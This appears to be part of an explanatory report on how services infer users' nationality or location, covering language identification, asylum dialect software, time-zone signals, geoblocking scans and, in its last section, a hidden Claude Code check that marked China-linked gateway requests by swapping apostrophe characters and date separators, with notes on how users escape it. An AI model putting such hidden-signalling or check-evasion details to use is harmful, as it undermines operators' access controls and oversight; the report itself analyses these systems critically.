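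The TOEFL results may be inflated, because the models could have seen the essays during training. Uluslu and colleagues' other two collections were not public when Meta released Llama 3.1, so those results are less likely to be inflated. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the text, often most steeply between 50 and 150 words, and many questions to a chatbot are shorter than that.

These tests contain equal numbers of writers from each language, unlike any real service. Suppose that 1% of a service's users are native Chinese speakers and the program is right 96% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the eight other languages, it will label 0.5% of everyone else's texts as Chinese, and about a third of the texts it labels as Chinese will be by people who are not native Chinese speakers. With the accuracy of the speech test, which covers six languages, that share rises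 to 79%. The learner tests also include no native English speakers, who might be most of the users of an American service. The program has to assign every writer to one of the languages it was given.

The origin of educated adults is harder to infer from their English than that of language students. Utami and Sasano trained their classifier on research abstracts from eight groups, including American and British English, and then tested it on papers in computational linguistics. Accuracy was lower on newer papers, and most of the drop came before ChatGPT existed, around the time machine translation became much better. Chinese authors remained recognisable. The classifier identified 86% of their most recent abstracts, but only 55% after GPT-4o had rewritten them. A restricted user who has a chatbot polish their English can therefore become much harder to detect.

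The papers do not give their writers' native languages, so Utami and Sasano had a language model guess each writer's country from the name, and kept a paper only if the guess was compatible with the country where the writer worked. That made the labels more reliable, but it mostly removed emigrants. A researcher from Wuhan who works in Toronto would drop out of the data, though an access check has to distinguish her from a researcher still in Wuhan.

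Language models also use clues other than grammar. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, asked Llama 3.3 to identify essay writers' native language as French, German, Italian or Spanish. It scored 96.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of each group found. The researchers then added a signature whose name and address suggested the wrong country, and told the model to ignore such clues. The score fell to 24.6, about the level of random guessing. Redacting names and places solved that problem, but a stereotyped remark about drinking espresso at the bar still cut the score to 28.3. In the team's more robust method, separate copies of the model analysed grammar, vocabulary and other features before another copy made the decision. False clues barely affected this method, but it scored only about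 74 on unaltered essays. An operator's general-purpose model may therefore decide that a user is Chinese because she mentions her grandmother in Chengdu.

### Dialect software in German asylum cases

Speech reveals more about a person's background than edited prose does, and since 2017 the German government has used software to help infer asylum seekers' origins from how they speak. The Sussex Centre for Migration Research links the software's introduction to the large number of asylum seekers who arrived in 2015 and 2016, and to the scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian.

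In Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), Juliane Beck describes how Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees tests the dialects of asylum applicants. An applicant over 14 whose identity documents are missing or suspect spends two or three minutes describing a picture over the telephone in their mother tongue. Software called DIAS compares the recording with statistical models of Dari, Farsi and five large Arabic dialect groups. It returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. An official then compares the result with the applicant's account of where they come from. Levantine Arabic is native to Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even a correct Levantine result cannot show that someone is Syrian.

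The German government's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, a November 2023 answer to questions from opposition members of parliament, puts the recognition rate for Arabic dialects at about 80% in 2017 and 87% in 2023. The members asked how often the results had been wrong, and the government replied that there was no "error rate" in that sense, since a report was only one clue to follow up in the asylum hearing.

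The published figures allow a rough estimate all the same. Officials used the software 29,632 times in 2022, and 22% of the reports did not support what the applicant had said. Suppose that the software recognises a truthful applicant's dialect 87% of the time, that every misrecognised dialect contradicts the applicant, and that it exposes every false claim. If *h* is the share of applicants who are truthful, then

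0.13h + (1 − h) = 0.22,

which makes h about 90%. Truthful applicants would then account for more than half of the reports that contradicted someone. At the 2017 rate of 80%, they would account for nearly nine tenths. The real proportion is probably lower, because a misrecognised dialect may still fit the applicant's story. The government also warned that officials had recorded the outcomes by hand, which limits their reliability. Even so, a contradicting report is much weaker evidence of lying than a recognition rate of 87% suggests.

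Such a report leads officials to question the applicant more closely about their origin. Beck points out that dialect is often the only evidence of origin besides the applicant's own statements, and that the Office could not say precisely how much weight it carries in decisions. If an official wrongly concludes that an applicant is lying about their nationality, the applicant may lose protection from a country where they are in danger. Beck expects the software to do worst with people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people whose speech has changed during years of migration. A German university evaluated the software in 2024, but the results were unpublished as of June 2026.

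Mark Liberman directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, the American organisation that supplied most of the training data. He told AlgorithmWatch, for *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*, that he was sceptical about training a machine to classify spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto, though he stressed that he was no expert on Persian languages. The Office stopped using the software for Pashto in April 2023.

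In 2004, 19 linguists published the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis*, aimed at governments that used recordings to judge asylum claims. The guidelines state that language analysis "can not be used reliably to determine national origin, nationality or citizenship", because states confer these and they have no necessary connection with speech. Speech can reveal where someone was *socialised*, meaning where they learned to be a member of a community. A child who moves from Damascus to Cairo at three will probably speak like an Egyptian but remain a Syrian citizen.

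The guidelines also warn that related people on both sides of a border may speak alike. Hazaras in Afghanistan and Pakistan, for example, speak the same variety of Dari. A linguist may be able to identify the region where such a speaker grew up but not the country. The group wanted experts to express their certainty in words such as "likely", since this kind of analysis does not lend itself to statistics, but DIAS reports percentages.

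### Guessing a country from names and conversation

A language model can use everything a person reveals, so it guesses nationality better than a grammar-based test, but it can still confuse neighbouring countries. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) compared language models with smaller neural networks that guess nationality from a name alone. The language model took Jordan Williams, who is Welsh, for an American. When it guessed the wrong nationality, it still named the right region in 86% of cases. Naming the wrong country in the right region is a small error for many purposes, but access rules often treat neighbouring countries in opposite ways.

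What people write in conversation can also suggest where they are from. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich reported that GPT-4 could infer attributes such as location and place of birth from people's Reddit comments with about 85% accuracy. But the test used profiles in which human readers had already found such clues, and it was not designed to distinguish emigrants from people who had stayed in their home country.

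More recent work addresses the matter indirectly. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) examines 2,520 chatbot responses to questions that did not name a country, on topics such as unemployment insurance, to see whether the language of the question affected which country's rules the chatbot applied. It warns that language is not a reliable guide to the country whose rules apply to the person asking. A chatbot that applies German law to a German-speaking user in Zurich, for example, has in effect assumed the wrong location. In *A Turing Test for "Localness"* (2025), human volunteers judged from a conversation whether the other person was local to a place. They recognised locals reliably but struggled to classify outsiders. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly how well chatbots infer their users' nationality from ordinary conversation, so any operator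 that relied on this would be using a signal with no published error rate.

### Who else speaks the language

Even knowing a user's native language for certain would not identify their country, because Chinese and Russian each have millions of speakers outside China and Russia. Official statistics count these speakers differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Place | Official source | Figure |
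|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2020 census | About 66% of residents aged six and over mainly used Mandarin |
| Singapore | 2020 census | 30% of residents aged five and over mostly spoke Mandarin at home, and another 9% other Chinese languages |
| Malaysia | 2020 census | 23% of citizens, about 6.9 million people, were ethnically Chinese |
| Kazakhstan | 2021 census | About 84% knew Russian |
| Latvia | 2011 census | 37% of those who stated a home language named Russian |
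| Israel | Government social survey, 2011 | 15% of adults were native Russian speakers |

A check for simplified Chinese would avoid flagging most Taiwanese users, because Taiwan writes Chinese in traditional characters and mainland China uses simplified ones. It would still flag Malaysians, whose Chinese-language schools teach simplified characters. The browser's language code may not help either. Google's Chrome, for instance, offers its interface in only two kinds of Chinese, zh-CN and zh-TW, so a Malaysian who prefers simplified characters chooses zh-CN, the code for Chinese as used in China.

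Russian has no comparable division. Kazakhs, Latvians and Israelis write it with the same alphabet and spelling as Russians. A writer in Riga may reveal their location by mentioning a local tax office, but that clue comes from the subject matter rather than the language. In Kazakhstan, knowing Russian is so common that it hardly distinguishes anyone. It does not indicate Russian ancestry either, since ethnic Russians made up only about 15% of the population in the 2021 census.

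Emigrants add to these numbers. The United Nations estimated that in 2020 about 10.8 million people born in Russia and 10.5 million born in China lived in other countries. These figures leave out children born abroad who grew up speaking Russian or Chinese. The US Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million people who spoke Chinese at home in 2019, and Australia's 2021 census counted about 685,000 who spoke Mandarin at home.

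Language is also least informative after an address check, which is when an operator is most likely to want it. Suppose that 1,000 people try to use a service in Chinese, 800 of them in China and 200 elsewhere. Flagging them all would be right 80% of the time. If the service first blocks Chinese addresses, which removes 720 of the 800, the 80 who remain are using relays or have misleading addresses. Flagging everyone who still writes in Chinese would then be right for 80 people out of 280, or 29%. The better the address check works, the larger the share of eligible people among the remaining Chinese speakers.

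### Offsets, named zones and Windows

The device clock is supposed to fill this gap, since it reflects place rather than ancestry. How much it reveals depends on which of two things the software reads. One is the *offset*, the difference between local time and Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). China's offset is UTC+8, which it shares with Singapore, Manila, Perth, Taipei, Kuala Lumpur and the Siberian city of Irkutsk. Moscow is at UTC+3 all year, like Istanbul and Nairobi. Riga, Kyiv and Tel Aviv share that offset during summer time, from late March to late October. A check for Moscow's offset would therefore wrongly flag many more Latvians in July than in January.

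A *named zone*, such as Asia/Shanghai, is an entry in a public database that volunteers maintain so that computers can convert times correctly, including past times. Most names combine a continent or ocean with a large city. Browsers give the name to any web page that requests it, and *Your time zone*, a page by the visitor-counting company Simple Analytics, shows how easily a service can match it to a country. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has also used the time zone.

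A time zone's name is a much better clue to a user's country than its UTC offset. *Determine the User Country of a Tweet* (2015) describes a program that guessed the country from the information attached to a tweet, with 82% accuracy on its largest dataset. The named time zone was one of its two best clues, while the offset did not improve its guesses. The program did best on countries with distinctive values, such as the Amsterdam time zone together with Dutch as the user's language.

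The time zone database groups places by clock time rather than by country. It treats Asia/Kuala_Lumpur as another name for Asia/Singapore because the two cities have kept the same time since 1970. It also has an Asia/Urumqi zone, at UTC+6, for the unofficial local time that many Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China, use. A check that looks only for Asia/Shanghai misses a device set to Asia/Urumqi.

Windows uses its own names for time zones. "China Standard Time" appears in the settings menu as "Beijing, Chongqing, Hong Kong, Urumqi". To give a web page a standard name, a browser has to translate the Windows name, usually with a table that the Unicode Consortium publishes. The table turns "China Standard Time" into Asia/Hong_Kong if the computer's region is Hong Kong, into Asia/Macau if it is Macau, and otherwise into Asia/Shanghai. A British banker in Hong Kong whose laptop still has its region set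 to the United Kingdom can therefore appear to be on Shanghai time even though its clock is correct. That would be a false flag on any service that admits Hong Kong but excludes the mainland. "Singapore Standard Time" similarly covers Malaysia and the Philippines, and becomes Asia/Singapore by default.

People also keep a foreign time zone on purpose. Someone abroad for a week may not bother to reset a laptop, especially since calendar programs would then shift every appointment. A student may keep home time for an online course, and a remote employee may keep the head office's time. The same habits cause the test to miss restricted users, such as an employee of a New York company who works in Shanghai with his laptop set to New York time.

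### How often the clock and the address disagree

An operator that compares a device's time zone with its network address needs to know how often the two disagree for innocent reasons. No published study appears to have measured this rate for ordinary users' devices, although three measurements of slightly different things come close.

*Where in the World are You?* compared the time zones in Twitter profiles with the locations that users' devices attached to their tweets. Across Cairo, Montreal, San Diego and Tokyo, 69% of 72,052 users had a time zone with the right offset, but in Montreal only 57% did. The zone's name was even less reliable. In a sample of 1,000 Montreal users, 231 had chosen Quito, the capital of Ecuador, which shares Montreal's winter offset. A service that trusted the name would have placed them in South America. However, these users had picked a zone from a list on a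 website, and some may never have looked at it again. A wrong clock on one's own laptop is harder to ignore, so the error rate for devices is probably much lower.

*Sundials in the Shade* (2019) examined 34,357 machines across the internet that answered timing requests in what looked like local time. The offset matched the time zone that MaxMind's database gave for the machine's address in 93% of cases and contradicted it in 4.8%. The remaining addresses had no time zone in the database. The comparison was lenient because it accepted either the summer or the winter offset. It also provides little evidence about people who travel, because the machines that answer such requests are often routers and servers that stay in one place.

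Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FP-Inconsistent*, bought visits to their own website from 20 sellers of fake traffic, one of whom promised visitors from Europe. Of that seller's visits, 99.8% came from IP addresses in European time zones, but only 56% of the browsers were set to a European time offset. Comparing the two signals can expose someone who disguises only the address.

Venugopalan and colleagues combined this comparison with many other rules and tested the full set on 2,206 requests from students at their own university. The rules wrongly flagged 3.2% of the requests. The researchers attributed these errors to students experimenting with tools that disguise the browser, and gave no separate figure for time zones. The rules also flagged every request from Tor, a browser that protects privacy by sending traffic through several relays, because its time zone did not match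 the apparent location. Another rule treated a request as suspicious if it added a new time zone to those already seen at the same address. Foreign students who share one address in a hall of residence could be flagged by that rule if they left their laptops on home time.

The comparison may be usable only if the missing rate is low. In the hypothetical service with 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to restricted users, a disagreement rate of 1% among eligible users would produce 990 false flags. A rate of 5%, roughly that of the machines in *Sundials in the Shade*, would produce 4,950. A service could estimate the rate from its own records by asking a random sample of users whose clock and address disagree to show where they are.

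## Scans of websites and services that block by country

An operator can sample its own records, but outsiders have to test its service remotely, by requesting the same page from many countries and comparing the responses. These scans measure how companies block in practice, which is mostly by IP address.

### How a scan recognises a block

A page that opens in Ohio may fail to open in Havana because its owner refuses Cuban visitors, the Cuban government censors it, or the connection failed. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (Afroz, Javed and colleagues, 2018) adds copyright, hosting costs and configuration mistakes, and points out that these causes overlap. A refusal by the website's own server can still be censorship if a government demanded it.

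The simplest evidence of a country block is the server's reply, which carries a numeric code such as 200 for success or 403 for "Forbidden". A code for legal obstacles, 451, was added in 2016, but few site owners use it, and *ICLab* found only 23 sites that did. A 403 is ambiguous, because servers also send it to visitors they take for robots, and scans are automated. McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *403 Forbidden*, reopened the 1,068 apparent blocks from their pilot scan in an ordinary browser and found that 286 of them (27%) were false alarms. All 286 involved Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies and shows the same refusal page for country blocks and suspected abuse.

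If no reply comes back, researchers trace how far the request got. Each packet carries a counter that every router lowers by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet and usually reports this to the sender, so sending the same request with a counter of 1, then 2, then 3 shows where it stops. A request that stops inside the user's country suggests state censorship, while one that stops in the site's network suggests that the site refused it. Researchers also repeat their requests to rule out temporary failures, and send control requests from other countries to check that the site is online.

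### Tor users, Africa and Pakistan

In 2016 Khattak and colleagues compared how websites treated Tor users and everyone else. On average, 3.6% of the 1,000 most popular sites refused Tor users. At least 1.3 million network addresses ignored connection attempts from Tor that they would have accepted from elsewhere. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) reports that many site owners did not know they were blocking users, because the block came with the abuse protection they got from Akamai or Cloudflare.

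In the same paper, the team looked for sites closed to whole regions. In May 2018 they requested 7,081 sites three times each from connections in nine countries. They kept only sites that always opened in the United States, never opened in the region under study, and failed in the same way each time, then checked these by hand. In Pakistan 42 sites were unavailable, and the team confirmed that the site's own server caused 14 of these failures. For Botswana, Kenya and South Africa together, the figures were 19 and 13. These are deliberate underestimates. Three of the confirmed sites, all hosted in India, blocked only Pakistan, perhaps because hackers in the two countries had been attacking each other's websites. The American retailer Williams-Sonoma and the Russian site Pikabu refused every African connection and no others.

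*A Bestiary of Blocking* covered many more sites by relying on Cloudflare, whose refusal pages include the reason. Of 85,421 Cloudflare sites, 524 blocked at least one of five test countries by name. Ukraine and Scotland make the fairest comparison because the researchers reached both through the same VPN provider. The Ukrainian connection met 257 country blocks and the Scottish one 161. The Ukrainian connection also met CAPTCHAs on 1,874 sites, compared with 309 for the Scottish one. Counting only outright refusals therefore misses much of the unequal treatment.

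### Sanctioned countries in 2018

McDonald and colleagues tested 8,003 popular sites from home connections in 177 countries. They counted only pages that openly announced a country block, requested each suspect site 20 more times, and required the refusal in at least 80% of attempts. They found 100 sites that blocked at least one country. The median country was blocked by three sites. The four most blocked countries, all under US sanctions, were Syria (71 sites), Iran (67), and Sudan and Cuba (66 each). China was blocked by 11 sites and Russia by 10.

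Hosting companies chose to impose much of this blocking. Of 108 popular sites on App Engine, Google's platform for running other people's web applications, 44 were closed to Cuba because Google applied its reading of US rules to the whole platform. A similar decision cut Cubans off from Bitly, which shortens web addresses. According to CircleID's *IBM's SoftLayer Cloud Infrastructure Service Blocks Cuba* (2016), Bitly had moved to a hosting service that blocked five sanctioned countries. Bitly links on other sites stopped working too, though the owners of those sites had made no decision about Cuba.

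### Russia in 2022 and calls over Wi-Fi in 2023

*Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2023) reports a scan made on 10 May 2022, less than three months after the full-scale invasion. The scan requested the 10,000 most popular sites from four connections in Russia and 15 in other countries. The researchers set aside 87 sites whose connections broke off inside Russia, a sign of state censorship. Of the 8,763 sites that worked from at least one location, 444 (5%) refused Russian visitors. The 444 included the textbook publisher Cengage and 11 North American universities, whose remote students in Russia lost access.

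Sixty-seven sites refused visitors from Russia and Kazakhstan but from none of the other test countries. The paper does not explain why. If the site owners were reacting to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they also blocked visitors from Kazakhstan, which was not involved.

Russia, in turn, blocked foreign visitors from many of its government sites. Of 542 sites, 136 opened only in Russia and another 112 only in Russia and Kazakhstan. Most of the blocks that the researchers could date began after the invasion, when volunteers were attacking Russian sites. Blocking foreign visitors made sense as a defence, but it also kept out Russian citizens abroad who needed the sites.

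Mobile operators also block by country. Wi-Fi calling lets a phone make ordinary calls over any internet connection, so a traveller can use it to avoid roaming charges. In July and August 2023, Gegenhuber and colleagues contacted operators' Wi-Fi calling servers through VPN and cloud services in more than 200 countries. On IPv4, 14.6% of operators blocked some countries, as did 65.2% of the few that offered the service on IPv6. These are minimum figures, because without SIM cards the team could detect only rules based on the caller's IP address. The people refused are the operator's own customers, correctly identified as being abroad. The researchers warn that this can leave them unable to make emergency calls.

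The scan's coverage depended partly on HideMyAss, a VPN service that advertised servers in 210 countries. McDonald and colleagues had avoided it because earlier research found that it manipulated the records used to locate its servers. The operators of the scanned sites and services probably consult similar records, so the scan may still show how they treat visitors who appear to be in a given country, even if the server was elsewhere.

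### Cuba in 2023

The most detailed scan of a single country concerns Cuba, which has been under a US embargo since the 1960s. In *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024) tested 10,093 sites between 11 and 22 May 2023. Most came from a list of the world's 10,000 most popular sites, and the rest were sites that Cubans had reported as blocked. A volunteer experienced in analysing Cuban internet traffic lent them a home connection in Cuba. They first requested every site from three rented servers in the United States and Britain and dropped those that failed there, which left 6,396. Many of the dropped sites were technical addresses that nobody visits directly. Because the Cuban connection was so unreliable, they retried the failures more slowly, with 30 seconds between batches.

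The team then examined every 403 and 451 reply, and any other page whose length differed by more than 30% from the version sent to the control servers. Software sorted these pages into 316 types. The team counted all types with a 403 or 451 code as geoblocking and read the others for phrases such as "unavailable in your region". They also traced the sites that sent no reply and found 14 that were censored in Cuba. After these exclusions, 546 sites, including Spotify, Zoom and Adobe, were blocking Cuba, or 8.5% of those that worked elsewhere.

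Ablove and colleagues report that 88% of these sites gave Cubans no informative notice. Their own breakdown implies about 86%, but the conclusion is the same:

| What a visitor in Cuba received | Sites |
|---|---|
| A page that explained the block, such as "Not available in your area" | 79 |
| A vague page, such as "Access Denied" | 182 |
| A page with only an error code, or a blank one | 135 |
| No page, because the connection failed | 151 |

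On a Cuban connection, a site that refuses to answer looks much like an ordinary network failure. The dating site Match.com mentions the embargo in its terms of service, but Cubans cannot open that page. Clearer notices would take almost no effort. Amazon's content delivery service, CloudFront, has two refusal pages that differ in one phrase, which states either that the site blocks the visitor's country or just "Request blocked".

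The team also sent a questionnaire to ten Cubans, reached through trusted contacts. Half were software developers or network administrators, so the group was far more technical than the population. All ten had seen 403 pages, but only five attributed vague browser errors to blocking by the site. Some blamed foreign sites for missing political content that the Cuban state had more likely censored. One of them named the news site CiberCuba, which the scan showed was censored. Nine used tools such as VPNs to get around the blocks, and one of them feared being discovered because such tools are considered illegal in Cuba. A tourist guide called the blocking "another form of segregation". Respondents said it mainly harmed their careers, online learning and ability to keep up with their field.

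It would be a mistake to conclude from these scans that blocking of Cuba grew eightfold, from 66 sites in 2018 to 546 in 2023. The researchers counted different things:

| Scan | Visitors from | Sites that worked or were tested | Refusals | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afroz and colleagues, May 2018 | Pakistan | 7,081 | 14 | Refusals traced to the site's server and checked by hand |
| McDonald and colleagues, 2018 | Cuba | 8,003 | 66 | Pages that openly announced a country block |
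| Ramesh and colleagues, May 2022 | Russia | 8,763 | 444 | Refusal pages and failed connections |
| Ablove and colleagues, May 2023 | Cuba | 6,396 | 546 | Refusal pages, all 403 and 451 replies, and failed connections |

The broad definition in the last row includes blocks that the earlier scans missed, but it probably also includes some that were not aimed at Cuba. A site may have refused the volunteer's address because of past abuse by someone else on the same network. The team had only one Cuban connection, so it could not test this.

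### What US law allowed

Some sites may have been obeying the law, but *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024), a companion article to the scan, argues that most did more than the law required. It traces the rules through general licences, which are standing permissions that anyone may use without applying. A 2010 licence allowed free services such as email, messaging and web browsing for Cubans other than certain officials of the government and the Communist Party. In 2015 the Treasury extended the licence to paid services and let even those officials use services "widely available to the public at no cost". Another 2015 change allowed online courses up to undergraduate level.

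| Type of service | Whom it had to refuse, as Oppenheimer and colleagues read the rules | Examples that refused all of Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Nobody | bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers |
| Free version and paid version | Barred officials and listed organisations, from the paid version only | Zoom, Spotify, Codecademy |
| Paid only | Barred officials and listed organisations | Tableau, Disney Plus |

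In six categories that the licences largely cover, including technology, communication and education, 44% of the blocking sites offered a free version. The polling company Gallup, whose news articles are free to read, blocked Cubans from its whole site, including an article on American opinion about relations with Cuba. Hola, which sells a VPN, blocked people who could have used it to evade their government's censorship. Banks had more reason to block, since sanctions regulate accounts heavily and a bank's website exists mainly to manage them.

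The rules were hard to interpret, however. Time reported in 2021 that most web services could operate in Cuba only under a special licence, whereas Oppenheimer and colleagues think the 2015 licence already covered them. Nobody has defined "undergraduate level" for an online course. The Treasury confirmed only in May 2024, a year after the scan, that free video conferencing and e-learning could qualify, and that a company may rely on what customers tell it in the ordinary course of business. The government could also withdraw the permission for free services, and a company that had never collected its users' identities would then be unable to comply. Ablove and colleagues found no case in which US authorities had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba. The sanctions settlements that worry companies mostly concerned payments and trades.

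The scan also cannot show that sanctions caused every block. Two researchers searched the legal pages of all 546 sites and found that 167 mentioned complying with embargoes. Many of the others probably had the same motive, but some may have been guarding against fraud or enforcing copyright licences. Fifty-eight of the companies were registered outside the United States, and six of those, including the Bank of Montreal, disclosed that they followed the US embargo or did not serve Cuba.

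Financial services have since become harder to use in Cuba. TRM Labs, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, reports that CoinEx, the most widely used international exchange there, barred Cuba in June 2026 and said it would block attempts to evade the ban with VPNs.

### Iran and the argument about over-compliance

Iran shows a similar gap between what the US government allowed and what companies did. In 2009 the State Department recommended a licence so that Iranians could download free, mass-market software. In 2018 McDonald and colleagues found 67 popular sites closed to visitors from Iran, 37 of them hosted on Google App Engine. They did not establish how many of those sites US licences covered.

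Access Now, a digital rights group that campaigns on this issue, blames over-compliance for much of the harm. Its *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023) argues that cutting people off pushes them towards pirated software or government-approved platforms, which expose them to surveillance. The group wants governments to write protections for internet access into every sanctions programme, instead of adding them after protests. United Against Nuclear Iran, which favours strong sanctions, has called claims that sanctions still impede Iranian activists' internet access "baseless". The scans are evidence against United Against Nuclear Iran's position on access to foreign websites. They don't show whether the people affected turned to less safe services, the part of Access Now's argument that most needs evidence.

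### Why owners block whole countries

Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues searched forums where site owners discuss blocking and found that the most common complaint was fraud. One shopkeeper received orders placed with stolen cards, some for delivery to the cardholder's real American address. Refusing to ship to Africa would not have stopped those orders, so he asked how to block all African traffic. Another said that orders from Nigeria stopped after he bought a blocking service. Some owners sent visitors from unwanted countries to a page that falsely said the site was down, which is one reason the absence of a blocking notice proves little about motive.

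A shop that expects no honest sales from a country loses nothing by refusing everyone there, so even a small risk of fraud can justify the block. Serving distant visitors can also be expensive. Fastly, which delivers web pages, charged more than twice as much in South Africa as in North America in 2018.

Legal risk is hardest on small organisations. The EU's data protection regulation, which took effect on 25 May 2018, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue. *A Bestiary of Blocking* compared 7,081 sites before and after that date from London, Frankfurt and Sofia, and found 74 that had stopped working in all three cities. Forty-seven of them gave a legal reason, and all 47 were local American news sites, including those serving Tucson and Omaha. Blocking European visitors saves a newspaper with few European readers a good deal of legal work, though many of the readers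 it loses may be local people who have moved or are travelling.

Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues compare the result to disparate impact and argue that large differences between regions need a strong justification. Fraud from one city is a weak justification for blocking a whole continent.

### Counting places instead of people

A scan counts the sites that block a country or region, but not the eligible people those sites turn away, since that would require knowing who tried to visit. A block by bioRxiv may affect a few thousand Cuban scientists and one by Spotify far more people, but each adds one to the total.

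Whether a refused Cuban is a false flag also depends on whether the standard is the company's own rule or the law. If a company has decided not to serve Cuba, everyone there is restricted under its rule, and an address check that locates users perfectly makes no mistakes. As Oppenheimer and colleagues read the law, a paid service needed to refuse only certain officials and listed organisations. By that standard, nearly every Cuban it refused was a false flag, even though the address check had located them all correctly.

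Country-based restrictions also affect travellers. A colleague of Afroz's team who was staying in Ghana could not open the American furniture shop West Elm's website, and PayPal required a code from a phone she had left in the United States. The department store Macy's told a would-be customer that its site was available only where it delivered, and did not reply when she said she wanted her order sent to an American address.

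Some sites also act on a wrong location. Aquapro.biz refused the *Bestiary* researchers in the United States and placed them in other countries, apparently at random. The American grocer Peapod refused every foreign test connection except one in Botswana, which its system had probably mistaken for an American one. In *The web really isn't worldwide*, McDonald thinks sites probably refuse some users wrongly because of such errors, but the scans can't show how many, because researchers choose connections whose location they know.

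Most scans also request only a site's front page, so they miss services that load for everyone but refuse some users later. A front-page scan could easily have missed Coursera's 2014 block, which stopped people in Cuba and other sanctioned countries from logging in to their accounts on the course site. Mobile apps may account for still more blocking that these scans miss. A 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Ablove and colleagues, found that 3,672 of 5,684 apps in Google's app store (65%) were unavailable in at least one of 26 countries.

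## A hidden check in Claude Code and the evasion of regional limits

Anyone who scans a service from outside has to infer its rules from its refusals. In the summer of 2026, programmers could read one detector's rules directly because Anthropic had shipped it in Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on customers' own computers. Claude Code reads and edits files, runs commands and sends requests to a Claude model over the internet.

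The Reddit user LegitMichel777 exposed the detector at the end of June, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. The detector had been in the program since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, but Anthropic did not mention it in the release notes. The web developer Thereallo (2026) published the decoded rules on 30 June in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, the software developer Schmalbach (2026) found that version 2.1.90 told the model the date directly, while 2.1.91 and the later versions he examined first put the date through a test.

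### What the check looked at

Claude Code normally contacts Anthropic's server directly, but users can send its requests through a gateway instead with a setting called ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL. The check ran only when that setting contained a gateway address. Otherwise, Claude Code sent an ordinary date, even for a programmer in Shanghai whose clock was set to Shanghai time.

An IP address check is least useful for users behind a gateway, because it locates only the gateway. Using a gateway is not suspicious in itself, and Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol* describes the requests a company's gateway should expect. According to the same document, one request, which checks whether a faster mode is available, skips the gateway and goes straight to Anthropic, so Anthropic may still learn some of these users' own addresses.

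The check first compared the gateway's hostname with a list of 147 domains. A hostname matched if it was one of them or a subdomain of one. Some entries belonged to large Chinese employers, such as Baidu, the retailer JD.com and the video site Bilibili. Others belonged to cloud services in Shanghai and Beijing, or to sites whose names advertised access to Claude. The first entry was "cn", so every hostname under China's national domain matched, which made a separate entry for an Ant Group domain ending in .cn redundant.

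The check also searched for 11 keywords anywhere in the hostname. Most were names of Chinese AI developers or their products, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu". The test was loose because some keywords have other meanings. "Moonshot" is an ordinary English word, and "minimax" is a term from game theory, so a statistics department that named its gateway after the minimax theorem would have matched.

A match on a developer's name could also have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers let programmers use their models in Claude Code by entering the developer's address in the gateway setting. If a programmer in Ohio had done this with DeepSeek's model, Claude Code would have marked the requests, but they would have gone to DeepSeek, and Anthropic would not have seen the marks.

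Finally, the check read the computer's time zone and tested for Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, the two names for mainland China. It did not look for Hong Kong or Macau, which Anthropic also excludes, or for Moscow or Tehran. Schmalbach found nothing that looked up the user's public IP address or tested for a VPN, and the published code did not check language.

### A mark in the punctuation

Claude Code gives the model background information, including a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The check recorded its results by changing two details of that sentence that hardly anyone would notice. Hiding a message inside something innocuous is called *steganography*.

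| What the check found | What Claude Code sent |
|---|---|
| Gateway's name matched neither list | The ordinary straight apostrophe |
| Gateway's name was on the domain list | A curly apostrophe (Unicode character U+2019) |
| Gateway's name contained a keyword | A similar character used in phonetic spelling (U+02BC) |
| Both | A small slanted stroke (U+02B9) |
| Time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi | Slashes instead of hyphens in the date |

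Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, so each request could carry the answers to three yes-or-no questions. Anthropic had also scrambled the two lists inside the program. Schmalbach called the method "not serious encryption", but it hid the names from a simple text search.

### Six users

The rules are simple enough to apply by hand. The table does this for six invented users.

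| User | Restricted under Anthropic's rules? | Result of the check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer in Shanghai using Anthropic's normal address | Yes, by location | Did not run | Missed |
| Programmer in Hong Kong using a gateway with a neutral name | Yes, by location | No mark, because Hong Kong has its own time zone | Missed |
| Chinese student in Boston using a university gateway, with her laptop on Shanghai time | No | Slashes in the date | Wrongly marked |
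| Lyon office of a Chinese manufacturer using a gateway with a .cn name | Yes, if the parent owns more than half of it | Changed apostrophe | Rightly marked if majority-owned |
| Berlin firm using its own gateway | No | No mark | Rightly left alone |
| Reseller with customers in China, after changing the settings that the check read | Yes | No mark | Missed |

In the six cases, the check misses three restricted users and marks one eligible user. They illustrate the gaps in the rules but cannot give an error rate, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many users of each kind there were. Other controls, such as IP address checks, may have caught the users this one missed.

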